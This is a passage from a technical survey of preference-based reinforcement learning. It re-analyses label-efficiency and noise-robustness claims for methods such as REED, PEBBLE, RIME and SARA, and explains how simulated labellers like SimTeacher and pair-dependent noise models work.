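With a fixed dataset, the simplest way to vary the number of comparisons is to remove some. If each size gets its own random sample, the sample of 200 may happen to contain better comparisons than the sample of 500, and the curve will dip by chance. Nested subsamples reduce this problem. The researcher shuffles the full dataset once and uses the first 50 comparisons, then the first 100, the first 200, and so on, so that each sample differs from the previous one only by the comparisons added.

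One shuffle isn't enough, since its first 50 comparisons may be unusual. It is better to repeat the whole procedure with, say, five shuffles, using the same five for every method. Because the subsets within each shuffle overlap, scores at neighbouring budgets are not independent. The gain from 200 to 500 comparisons should therefore be calculated within each shuffle and then averaged across shuffles.

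If the dataset comes from an earlier online run, the order has to be random, not chronological, because the first 50 comparisons mostly show an untrained agent. A random 50 will still include segments from a policy that learned from the full budget, so the result will probably look better than a real online run with 50 comparisons would.

The number of comparisons also says little about how many different segments are in the data. With 1,035 comparisons, a dataset could contain 2,070 segments that each appear once, or just 46 segments with every possible pair compared (46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035). The experiments in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) include datasets of both kinds. Cutting each one to 50 random comparisons has very different effects:

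| Dataset | Comparisons | Different segments | Comparisons per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each segment used once | 1,035 | 2,070 | 1 |
| The same, cut to 50 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 46 segments, every pair | 1,035 | 46 | 45 |
| The same, cut to 50 | 50 | about 41 | about 2.4 |

In the first dataset, the smaller budget removes 95% of the behaviour that the reward model can learn from. In the second, it keeps almost all the behaviour and mainly removes extra comparisons of the same segments. When an oracle provides the labels, most of those extra comparisons add no information. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so about 200 well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank 46 segments and infer the other 800 or so labels. A curve from the second dataset could therefore flatten early even if the reward model would benefit greatly from more segments.

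Repeats are more useful when some labels are wrong, because a segment with 45 comparisons can lose a few through wrong labels and still end up near its true rank. A study should report the number of different segments along with the number of comparisons. It should also keep test segments out of the training set.

### Calculating how many labels a method saves

On a graph with the budget along the bottom, comparing budgets at equal scores means reading across from one curve to the other, not up from one to the other. These are the scores that Metcalf and colleagues report with an oracle and state observations:

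| Task | Method | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped-walk | PEBBLE | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped-walk | Contrastive REED | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Walker-walk | PEBBLE | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Walker-walk | Contrastive REED | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah-run | PEBBLE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
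| Cheetah-run | Contrastive REED | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

On walker-walk, PEBBLE scores 0.74 with 500 comparisons. REED reaches that score somewhere between 50 comparisons, where it scores 0.62, and 100, where it scores 0.78. A score of 0.74 is 0.12 / 0.16, or 75%, of the way between those two scores. Since the numbers of comparisons tested are spaced by ratios, the estimate should use a logarithmic scale, which gives 50 × 2^0.75 ≈ 84 comparisons. By this estimate, PEBBLE needs 500 / 84, or about six, times as many comparisons as REED to reach the same score.

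The same calculation for cheetah-run gives 353 comparisons, a 1.4-fold saving. On quadruped-walk, REED with 50 comparisons is already well above PEBBLE's 0.56, so the saving is more than tenfold. Finding out how much more would require tests with fewer than 50 comparisons.

Metcalf and colleagues write in their abstract that REED improves sample efficiency by an order of magnitude, and that on these three tasks it does as well with 50 labels as existing approaches do with 500. Measured by normalised return, the claim about 50 labels is true only for quadruped-walk. Normalised return averages over all of training, so the claim might be more accurate for the final policies. The abstract also reports whichever version of REED did better on each task. The 83% for quadruped-walk is from Contrastive REED, and the 66% for walker-walk is from Distillation REED.

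The main results list a score of 0.31 for Contrastive REED on quadruped-walk with 50 comparisons, but the full results in the appendix list 0.83. The conference version by Metcalf and colleagues contains the same mismatch. The higher figure is probably correct because it matches the abstract. The main results also list 0.83 for Meta-Reward-Net on this task, with the same standard deviation of 0.12, so the two entries may have been swapped. If 0.31 were correct, REED would need about 81 comparisons to match PEBBLE's performance with 500, and the saving would be about sixfold.

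These estimates are less precise than they look. Moving PEBBLE's walker-walk score up or down by one standard error changes the saving from about fourfold to almost eightfold, even before allowing for the uncertainty in REED's scores. The saving is also hard to estimate when scores don't rise steadily with more comparisons. On cheetah-run, PEBBLE scores 0.71 with 200 comparisons, while REED scores 0.70 with 50, 0.64 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The saving is almost fourfold if 0.70 counts as a match and 1.2-fold if it doesn't. It helps to fit a curve that never falls to each method's scores before estimating the saving. Resampling the runs at each budget and repeating the calculation then gives a range for the saving.

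The batch size affects the result too. The walker-walk estimate compares PEBBLE using batches of 50 with REED using batches of 5 to 10. The true saving is larger than sixfold if small batches hurt REED, and smaller if they help.

The saving can also vary along the curve, so it is worth calculating at more than one score. On sweep into, REED needs about 3,600 comparisons to match PEBBLE's score with 10,000, a saving of about 2.8-fold. But with 20,000 comparisons, PEBBLE scores 0.53 and REED 0.50, so there is no measurable saving. On button press, REED similarly needs 2,500 comparisons to match PEBBLE's score with 5,000, but with 20,000 REED scores 0.65 and PEBBLE 0.72. Neither gap at 20,000 is larger than its standard error, so the results show that REED's advantage is no longer visible, but not that PEBBLE overtakes it.

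## Simulating a labeller who makes mistakes

Tests with an oracle can't measure how well a method works when some labels are wrong, so many studies use SimTeacher or a variant of it. Lee and colleagues wrote this labelling program for B-Pref. It has five settings, each of which adds a different human fault.

### How SimTeacher labels a pair

The program adds up the ground-truth reward over each segment and then follows these steps:

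1. Skip. If both sums are below the skip threshold, the program discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either segment.
2. Call a tie. If the sums differ by less than the equality threshold, the label is a tie.
3. Choose. For any other pair, the program picks a segment at random, using the probability below.
4. Slip. With a fixed mistake probability, the program reverses its choice.

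The probability in step 3 is

P(A over B) = exp(β × D(A)) / (exp(β × D(A)) + exp(β × D(B)))

D(A) is a weighted sum of the ground-truth rewards in segment A. The last step counts in full, and each earlier step counts γ times as much as the step after it, where γ is the discount. If γ is 1, D(A) is the plain sum. If γ is 0.9, the last seven steps of a 50-step segment carry more than half the total weight. The rationality β controls how reliably the program picks the segment with the higher sum. At β = 0 it picks either segment with equal probability, and as β grows it approaches an oracle.

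Fixed thresholds would not suit every task because reward scales differ. Lee and colleagues set both thresholds to 10% of the current policy's average return over a segment. If the policy's return is 600 in a 1,000-step episode, its average return over a 50-step segment is 30, so both thresholds are 3. As the policy improves, the thresholds rise, and the program skips or marks as ties some pairs for which it would earlier have given a preference.

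Here is an invented pair of segments from walker-walk at that point in training. In segment A, the agent earns 0.2 per step for ten steps, then falls over and earns nothing more, for a total of 2.0. In segment B, it lies on the ground for 40 steps and then earns 0.15 per step while getting up, for a total of 1.5.

| Teacher | Difference from the oracle | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
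| Noisy (B-Pref's "Stoc") | β = 1 | A with 62% probability, B with 38% |
| Mistake | Mistake probability 0.1 | A with 90% probability, B with 10% |
| Skip | Skip threshold 3 | None |
| Equal | Equality threshold 3 | Tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B |

The myopic teacher picks B because the weighted sums are 0.02 for A and 0.98 for B. Most pairs show less difference between the teachers. For example, if two segments had evenly spread rewards totalling 40 and 20, every teacher except the mistake teacher would almost always choose the one with the higher total.

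Anyone reusing the program should check the settings against the code. In Lee and colleagues' released code, a rationality of −1 means a perfectly rational teacher, and the 0.1 for skipping and ties is the multiplier, not the threshold. The appendix of the B-Pref paper gives the mistake teacher a mistake probability of 0, which would make it an oracle, but the main text and the code both use 0.1.

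### Why a setting is not an error rate

At a rationality of 1, the noisy teacher picks the worse segment with probability 1 / (1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two sums. A gap of 0.5 gives an error rate of 38%, and a gap of 5 gives 0.7%.

In cheetah-run, the reward rises with speed. Early in training, the teacher might compare a segment at 0.2 metres per second with one at 0.3. Over 50 steps, these earn total rewards of 1.0 and 1.5, so the teacher gets 38% of such pairs wrong. Later it might compare segments at 5 and 6 metres per second, which earn 25 and 30. It gets almost all of those pairs right, even though the speeds differ by only 20%, compared with 50% in the earlier pair.

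These two invented labelling sessions show the effect on the overall error rate:

| Session | Gaps of the four pairs | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 | 30% |
| Late | 2, 5, 10, 20 | 3% |

Multiplying every reward in a task by ten would have the same effect, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. Lee and colleagues adjusted the skip and equality thresholds for the scale of the rewards but kept the rationality at 1 for every task.

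Metcalf and colleagues' results for each teacher fit this explanation. They describe the noisy teacher as the noisiest of the six. On quadruped-walk with 2,000 labels, this teacher lowered PEBBLE's score from 0.94 to 0.56. But on the two manipulation tasks, averaged over four budgets, PEBBLE scored 0.45 with the noisy teacher, 0.42 with the oracle and 0.29 with the mistake teacher. The noisy teacher may have made few errors on these tasks because the gaps were large, but we would need its error rates to confirm that.

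The mistake teacher's setting is its average error rate. With 50 labels and a mistake probability of 0.1, about nine runs in ten will contain between two and eight wrong labels. The noisy teacher errs mostly on close pairs, whereas the mistake teacher is equally likely to mislabel any pair, even one comparing a fall with a steady walk. Li and colleagues describe both teachers with one function that gives the probability that each pair's label is flipped.

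### Measuring the error rate

The realised error rate is the share of wrong labels in the data that a method actually learned from. It takes almost no extra computing, because the program already knows both returns:

1. Log every pair that the method submits, with the two ground-truth returns, the teacher's response and the number of the session.
2. Compare each label with the oracle's. Leave out pairs with exactly equal returns, since neither choice would be wrong.
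3. Divide the number of labels that name the worse segment by the number that name a winner. Report ties and skipped pairs as separate shares.
4. Do this for each run and session, then report the average and the range for every method. A single figure for the whole study could hide a fall from 30% to 3% during training.
5. If the methods have different error rates, repeat the main comparison with the rates matched.

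The noisy teacher's error rate can be matched by adjusting its rationality. In the invented sessions above, a rationality of about 4.5 gives 10% errors in the early session, and about 0.45 gives 10% in the late one. Recalculating the rationality at every session keeps the error rate equal across methods. However, it also makes the teacher less discerning as the agent improves, which may not be realistic. Reporting results for both a fixed rationality and a fixed error rate would show whether the choice affects the comparison.

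In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) test a method that groups users with similar preferences, and report that their two noise levels changed 16% and 28% of the labels. Readers need figures like these, which they can interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### Different versions of the same teacher

Studies that cite B-Pref don't always use its definitions. For example, the skip teacher in the REED paper discards a random 10% of pairs, which only makes the dataset smaller. B-Pref's skip teacher discards pairs in which both segments are poor, which also changes the kind of behaviour the reward model learns from.

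The REED paper also describes the equal teacher differently. In its version, the teacher calls a tie when the returns differ by less than 0.5% of the average recent return. If that means the return of a whole episode, the threshold is practically the same as B-Pref's on the locomotion tasks. B-Pref uses 10% of an average segment's return, and a 50-step segment is a twentieth of a 1,000-step episode, so its threshold is also about 0.5% of an average episode's return.

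Metcalf and colleagues' mistake teacher gives wrong labels to 10% of the pairs in each session. With a budget of 50 there are only five pairs per session, so 10% is half a pair. Depending on the rounding, a program that followed this description literally would get either none or 20% of the labels wrong. They also write that they used the B-Pref code for all their experiments, so their labels may have followed B-Pref's rules instead.

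Other studies change how the faults combine. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five faults to every pair, and uses end-weighted sums for the skip and equality tests, where B-Pref uses plain sums. Such a teacher may resemble a person more closely, but unlike B-Pref, it doesn't separate one fault from another. Kim and colleagues choose one of the five faults at random for each label. They had to adapt faults such as ties, which B-Pref defines for pairs, because their users rate single segments as good or bad.

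A study also has to say whether skipped pairs count towards the budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 and the teacher skips 300 of the first 1,000 pairs. The reward model learns from 700 labels if skips count; otherwise, the method submits more pairs until it has 1,000 labels. Counting skips measures human effort better, because a person has to watch both segments before rejecting them. With B-Pref's thresholds, the number of skips also depends on the policy, so two methods with the same budget can end up with different numbers of labels. Reporting both the pairs submitted and the labels received solves this.

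### Labels from the learner's own formula

With a rationality of 1, a discount of 1 and the other faults off, SimTeacher generates labels from the true rewards using the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model uses to infer rewards from labels. The labels therefore match the reward model's assumptions, including how often the teacher makes mistakes. An experiment with these settings tests how well methods recover rewards when their model of the labeller is correct, which is easier than learning from people who judge in some other way.

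The regret model from Knox and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. In a task with predictable outcomes, a segment's regret is V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)), where V is the best return the agent could still get from a state. In their task where each step gives a reward of −1, suppose the agent is six steps from its goal, so V(start) is −6. Two steps towards the goal leave V(end) at −4, so the regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. After one step away and one step back, V(end) is still −6, so the regret is 2. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, but a teacher that puts regret into the same kind of formula picks the direct route 88% of the time.

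A reward model that assumes labels depend on summed reward would fit those labels incorrectly, however many there are and whatever their error rate. An experiment that generates its labels from summed reward can't show this problem.

Knox and colleagues also prove that noiseless summed-reward labels may not contain enough information to find the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons. In a simple invented example, one action always earns 1, and another earns either 10 or nothing with equal probability. An oracle ranks the outcomes 10, 1 and 0, and it would give the same labels if the large prize were 1.5. The second action averages 5 with the prize of 10 but only 0.75 with the prize of 1.5, so these labels can't show which action is better. A noisy teacher with a rationality of 1 would reveal the difference, because it would almost always prefer 10 to 1 but would prefer 1.5 to 1 only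 62% of the time.

The noisy teacher's errors therefore carry information about the size of the rewards, while the mistake teacher's don't. If the mistake teacher labelled one pair many times, the formula would fit best with a reward gap of log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, whether the true gap was 0.5 or 50. A reward model can therefore learn more from one teacher than from another with the same realised error rate.

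One way to check for this bias is to relabel the same pairs with a regret-based teacher. The estimates of V this requires can come from the policy already trained on the ground-truth reward to normalise returns. If the methods then rank differently, the original ranking depended on the assumption about how people judge. Using a regret-based teacher also assumes that the labeller can recognise the best behaviour, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true of people with little expertise in the task.

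### How much damage wrong labels do

In the B-Pref experiments, PEBBLE and PrefPPO both did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and noisy teachers. On quadruped-walk, the skip and equal teachers led to better results than the oracle. This may be partly because a tie gives the reward model evidence that two returns are close, which an oracle's label never does.

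Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a common remedy for wrong labels. It replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, which discourages the reward model from making extreme predictions. The gains were marginal, which isn't surprising, since smoothing softens the nine correct labels in every ten as much as the wrong one. The test covered only PEBBLE on walker-walk, with 500 labels from the mistake teacher and five runs, so it is weak evidence about smoothing in general.

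Testing only one error rate can also be misleading. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to learn a correction to a rough reward that is available before training, such as the distance between the robot's hand and an object. On button press with 10% mistakes, the version with a hand-written starting reward succeeded 98.8% of the time, about as often as a policy trained on the true reward, but with 15% mistakes it succeeded only 46.0% of the time. Rajaram and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues in which Bradley-Terry reward models got worse once more than 10% of the labels were wrong. It therefore makes sense to test error rates on both sides of 10%, for example 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%.

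Cao and colleagues also report baseline success rates of 71.8% with noisy labels and 16.0% with 10% mistakes. One baseline was PEBBLE trained for 300,000 steps and the other was Meta-Reward-Net trained for 500,000 steps, so the difference doesn't show that mistakes are worse than noise.

### Is REED more robust to mistakes?

Metcalf and colleagues write that the benefits of REED are especially pronounced when the teacher gives wrong labels. If so, REED's advantage over PEBBLE should be larger with the mistake teacher than with the oracle. These are some of their results for PEBBLE and Contrastive REED with state observations:

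| Task | Labels | PEBBLE, oracle | PEBBLE, mistakes | REED, oracle | REED, mistakes | REED's gain, oracle | REED's gain, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped-walk | 200 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Quadruped-walk | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
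| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

On quadruped-walk, the gain shrinks from 0.54 to 0.16 with 500 labels. This interaction of −0.38 is about three times its standard error. The gain also shrinks at each of the other five budgets. On button press, it grows at all four budgets, but the average increase of 0.13 is less than twice its standard error.

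Across the 24 combinations of task and budget, REED's gain over PEBBLE, measured as a difference in score, is smaller with mistakes in 15, larger in eight and unchanged in one. REED still scores higher than PEBBLE with the mistake teacher in 22 of the 24, so it is usually the better choice when labels are wrong, but this is because it is better in general.

The results with the noisy teacher support the claim somewhat more. On quadruped-walk with 2,000 labels, PEBBLE kept 60% of its oracle score and REED kept 77%. In absolute terms, REED's gain grew only from 0.36 to 0.44, an increase that could be due to chance.

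#### Near-failure hides the effect of noise

On quadruped-walk with 500 labels, mistakes lower PEBBLE's score by only 0.08, compared with 0.46 for REED. PEBBLE's small drop is weak evidence of robustness, because it scores 0.38 with just 50 labels from an oracle and the other 450 add only 0.18. Mistakes are unlikely to lower a score by more than correct labels raised it, so PEBBLE's score had much less room to fall than REED's.

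On the sweep into task with 2,500 labels, both methods are close to failure, and the teacher's mistakes lower PEBBLE's score only from 0.15 to 0.13 and REED's from 0.21 to 0.19. With 20,000 labels, the same teacher lowers PEBBLE's score from 0.53 to 0.26.

The results of Cao and colleagues have the same problem. When the rate of mistakes rises from 10% to 15%, the success rate of their method with the hand-written reward falls by 53 percentage points. The baseline's success rate falls by 14 points, but it was only 16% to begin with, so it could not have fallen much further.

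Dividing by the oracle score only partly helps, because a policy that has learned nothing can still earn some reward. A better approach is to compare the methods at budgets where they do equally well with an oracle, even if those budgets differ. On quadruped-walk with an oracle, PEBBLE scores 0.94 with 2,000 labels and REED scores 0.95 with 200. With mistakes they score 0.55 and 0.53, so there is no sign that either is more robust. On button press with 10,000 labels, PEBBLE scores 0.66 with an oracle and REED scores 0.65, and mistakes lower these scores by 0.19 and 0.04. This is the fairest of the comparisons that favour REED, but the difference of 0.15 is slightly smaller than its standard error, so confirming it would take many more than ten seeds.

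## Errors that depend on the pair being compared

The mistake teacher mislabels all pairs at the same rate, but people are more likely to mislabel a pair when its two segments look alike. Errors whose probability depends on the segments being compared are called pair-dependent noise. Researchers have mostly used uniform noise to test methods for handling wrong labels, so those methods may look more robust than they are.

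### Why uniform errors are an easy test

Suppose a careful labeller prefers segment A to segment B with probability p, and a share e of the labels is then reversed at random. The chance that the final label names A is

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

With e = 0.2, this is 0.74 for p = 0.9 and 0.56 for p = 0.6. The errors weaken both preferences but reverse neither, so a reward model with enough labels can still learn which segment is better. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for classifiers. With two classes, uniform errors don't change the best possible classifier's decisions until the error rate reaches 50%.

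Uniform errors average out only when there are enough labels. Cao and colleagues' button-press experiment had few, which is why a uniform error rate of 15% did so much damage.

If e varies from pair to pair, even unlimited labels may not help. An overall error rate of 10% could mean the labeller always gets one kind of pair wrong, and more labels for those pairs would only reinforce the mistake. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the formula above with a separate e for each pair, and criticise earlier robust methods for assuming a fixed rate. Randomly flipping a fixed share of pairs is still common, though, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes it as a standard protocol.

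Errors on obvious pairs may do more harm than errors on close ones. In synthetic experiments by Oyen and colleagues, the most harmful errors were on the examples farthest from the boundary between classes, and they lowered accuracy considerably even at rates of 10% and 20%. The equivalent in preference data is a labeller who gets obvious pairs wrong.

### How RIME filters labels

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, build on PEBBLE and add a filter that compares each label with the reward model's own prediction. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a label that names a winner is −log of the probability that the model gave to that winner. After each labelling session, RIME takes these steps:

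1. Calculate the divergence for every label collected so far.
2. Set a lower threshold of −log ρ + 0.5ρ + βs. Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels used in the last update, s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training.
3. Keep the labels whose divergence is below this threshold.
4. Flip the labels whose divergence is above 6.9, which means that the model gave the named winner less than a 0.1% chance.
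5. Leave out the labels in between and train the reward model on the rest.

If ρ is 0.5 and s is 1, the lower threshold late in training is 0.69 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.94, so RIME keeps a label if the model gave the label's winner at least a 14% chance. Early in training, when β is 3, a 2% chance is enough. The looser threshold makes RIME less likely to discard correct labels for unfamiliar behaviour.

The filter depends on accurate predictions from the reward model, so RIME also gives the model a warm start. During the exploration phase before the first labels, RIME trains the model to predict the exploration reward, then continues training from those weights instead of random ones.

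Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with the mistake teacher at five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs per condition. These are the averages over all five rates, with standard deviations:

| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | Return | 692 ± 193 | 838 ± 133 |
| Cheetah-run | Return | 605 ± 127 | 602 ± 96 |
| Quadruped-walk | Return | 209 ± 107 | 416 ± 181 |
| Button press | Success | 50% ± 30 | 86% ± 23 |
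| Sweep into | Success | 19% ± 30 | 52% ± 43 |
| Hammer | Success | 26% ± 32 | 42% ± 42 |

RIME does much better than PEBBLE on most tasks, but the averages don't show that both methods received at least twice as many labels at error rates of 20% and above as at lower rates. This is fair to PEBBLE, but the extra labels make errors look less harmful than they are. On walker-walk with 500 labels, RIME's return fell from 909 at 10% errors to 493 at 30%. With 1,000 labels at 30% errors, it was 741.

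The filter and the warm start help much more together than separately. On walker-walk with a 30% error rate, PEBBLE scored 431. Adding only the warm start raised the score to 483, adding only the filter raised it to 457, and adding both raised it to 741.

RIME's filter cannot reliably detect wrong labels for close pairs. If the model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, the correct label and the wrong label both have a divergence of 0.69, so no threshold can separate them. A wrong label for an obvious pair is much easier to detect. Errors on obvious pairs are common under uniform noise but rare when the noise is concentrated on close pairs.

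### How SARA encodes preferred sets

SARA, the method of Rajaram and colleagues, doesn't try to identify wrong labels. It works from a fixed dataset in these steps:

1. Put every winning segment in a preferred set and every losing segment in a non-preferred set, and discard the information about which segment beat which. Tied segments go in both sets.
2. Encode each segment as a vector with a transformer, a type of neural network that can weigh parts of its input differently.
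3. Split each set into two random halves, and encode each half as a single vector with a second transformer.
4. Train both networks so that the two preferred halves get similar vectors, the two non-preferred halves get similar vectors, and the preferred and non-preferred vectors differ. Reshuffle the halves on every pass through the data.
5. After training, encode the whole preferred set as one vector. The reward at each time step is the cosine similarity between this vector and the encoding of the agent's behaviour so far.

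A wrong label puts one poor segment among a hundred or more preferred ones that have little in common with it. The drawback of pooling preferred segments is that a mediocre segment that beat a terrible one counts as much as an excellent one.

The averages below come from the published results for six datasets of simulated walking, hopping and kitchen tasks, with eight seeds per condition. Returns are normalised so that 100 is roughly expert performance. PT is a transformer reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, and PT+ADT also drops the labels with the largest losses. DPPO trains a policy from preferences without a reward model.

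| Method | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| PT | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| PT+ADT | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |

SARA's lead over PT grows from 1.0 points without added errors to 10.6 points at 20%, a pattern needed to claim that SARA is more robust to errors. However, about 85% of that growth comes from the two hopper datasets, so the evidence is weaker for the other four.

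Encoding whole sets seems to matter. When Rajaram and colleagues instead encoded segments individually and used a Bradley-Terry reward model, the return fell from 84 to 65 on one hopper dataset with 10% errors, but barely changed on a walker dataset with many expert segments.

All the added errors were uniform, which favours SARA. If a labeller consistently preferred one kind of poor behaviour, the preferred set would contain many similar poor segments, and the encoding could include them in the pattern.

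The labels also came from people, so their existing errors may not be uniform across pairs. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, human labels contradict the ground-truth reward for 60% and 55% of pairs. Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on pen datasets with the same names. If 60% of the labels already contradict the reward, flipping a random 20% of them lowers that share to 56%, so the added noise would make the labels agree with the reward slightly more often.

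### Li and colleagues' noise types

Li and colleagues tested RIME directly on pair-dependent noise. They define a function N(A, B), the probability that the teacher reverses the correct label for a pair. Uniform noise makes N a constant. Their other types are:

- **Trajectory similarity.** N = min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the two segments, so similar segments get more errors. One version measures d on the raw states and actions. The other uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each segment into a shorter vector.
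- **Feature magnitude.** N = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × sign(Δ) × log(1 + |Δ|))), where Δ is the average size of the joint torques in A minus that in B, and β is 1. The idea is that forceful, unstable movements are hard to judge.
- **Small margin.** N = 1 if the reward model's predicted returns for A and B differ by less than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is set so that the chosen share of pairs falls below it.
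- **Hybrid.** Each pair gets a score of α × (feature score) + (1 − α) × (uncertainty score), where the feature score is similarity or magnitude and the uncertainty score is high when the predicted margin is small. The pairs with the highest scores get wrong labels.
- **Adversarial.** The errors go to the pairs where the wrong label is closest to the model's prediction, because RIME's filter is least likely to remove them.

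The magnitude formula needs care when reused because its result depends on the order of the two segments. It is printed with "sin", but the text describes a sign function. If Δ is 1, the probability of flipping the label, N, is 67%, but if the same segments appear in the opposite order, Δ is −1 and N is 33%. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, so with random ordering the formula would flip half of all labels. Getting 10% errors takes a further step, such as ranking the pairs and flipping only the top 10%.

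Li and colleagues tried several values of α for the magnitude hybrids and list an "optimum" between 0.1 and 0.9 for each task and error rate. If they chose the values that did the most damage, the comparison with uniform noise is biased, because uniform noise has no parameter to tune. The similarity hybrids all use α = 0.5.

### What happened to RIME and the other methods

The main experiments used error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs per condition, which is few for returns that vary this much. Walker-walk and cheetah-run had 1,000 labels and quadruped-walk had 4,000. These are RIME's final returns at two of the rates, with standard deviations:

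| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 ± 99 | 363 ± 177 | 652 ± 84 | 473 ± 83 | 575 ± 270 | 313 ± 194 |
| Magnitude | 905 ± 98 | 625 ± 94 | 642 ± 65 | 440 ± 86 | 568 ± 168 | 216 ± 70 |
| Similarity, raw | 777 ± 139 | 517 ± 228 | 585 ± 80 | 381 ± 106 | 443 ± 134 | 214 ± 135 |
| Similarity, VAE | 884 ± 163 | 663 ± 173 | 601 ± 66 | 369 ± 163 | 402 ± 274 | 230 ± 152 |
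| Margin | 918 ± 65 | 498 ± 130 | 550 ± 222 | 182 ± 114 | 460 ± 240 | 195 ± 118 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 728 ± 98 | 338 ± 201 | 522 ± 197 | 403 ± 50 | 478 ± 161 | 130 ± 67 |
| Similarity hybrid, raw | 762 ± 134 | 369 ± 169 | 562 ± 89 | 295 ± 132 | 326 ± 179 | 156 ± 129 |
| Similarity hybrid, VAE | 829 ± 137 | 267 ± 144 | 569 ± 68 | 433 ± 181 | 523 ± 164 | 150 ± 57 |
| Adversarial | 898 ± 84 | 550 ± 157 | 565 ± 151 | 408 ± 139 | 508 ± 228 | 85 ± 34 |

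At a 10% error rate, RIME's average return was lower with the other noise types than with uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons (eight noise types on three tasks). The counts were 11, 18 and 16 at error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. These comparisons are not independent, because all eight noise types on a task are compared with the same five uniform-noise runs. If those runs went unusually well, every other type of noise would look harder. On quadruped-walk at 10%, the difference between uniform and magnitude noise is 7 points, far less than the uniform runs' standard deviation of 270.

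Adversarial noise did less damage than uniform noise on walker-walk, although it was designed to get past RIME's filter. Magnitude noise also often did less damage than uniform noise, including on some Meta-World tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect the errors when they all fall on segments with large torques.

They also ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which filters labels. They write that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases on cheetah-run, 63% on walker-walk and 56% on quadruped-walk. The percentages are lower when calculated from their published averages, in which another method beat RIME in 26 of 32 cases on cheetah-run (81%), 16 on walker-walk (50%) and 9 on quadruped-walk (28%). The 32 cases for each task cover uniform noise and the seven other noise types tested on all four methods, each at four error rates.

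Missing first place is also weak evidence against a method when four are compared. If all four were equally good, RIME would miss first place 75% of the time, but it did so in only 51 of 96 cases (53%). RIME had a higher average than PEBBLE in 62 of the 96. PEBBLE won more often on cheetah-run, sometimes by a lot. With 40% raw similarity hybrid noise on that task, RIME's return was 0.04 ± 0.08 and PEBBLE's was 280 ± 206.

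SURF often performed worst. It trains on the reward model's own confident predictions, so a model that has learned from wrong labels can produce more wrong labels. On cheetah-run with 10% uniform noise, SURF scored 396, while the other three methods scored between 635 and 655. Li and colleagues describe RUNE as generally the most stable. PEBBLE did worse with magnitude hybrid noise than with uniform noise in 11 of 12 cases, though one of those differences was only 2 points.

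The clearest sign that RIME's advantage depends on the noise comes from button press with 30% errors:

| Method | Uniform noise | Margin noise |
|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,782 ± 499 | 865 ± 604 |
| PEBBLE | 259 ± 143 | 518 ± 395 |
| RIME's lead | 2,523 | 347 |

The lead shrinks by 2,176 points, more than five times the standard error. Uniform noise is easier for RIME because its filter can find many of the errors, but PEBBLE did better with margin noise.

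A filter can do better with information about which pairs are likely to be mislabelled. On walker-walk with similarity noise, Li and colleagues gave RIME the type and rate of the noise and trained it only on the least suspicious pairs. This consistently beat ordinary RIME, but that information wouldn't be available for a real labeller.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model can act as the teacher by looking at images of two states and choosing the better one. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The model first described the differences between the images, then used that description to pick the one closer to the goal. Li and colleagues excluded pairs from training when the model answered "unsure".

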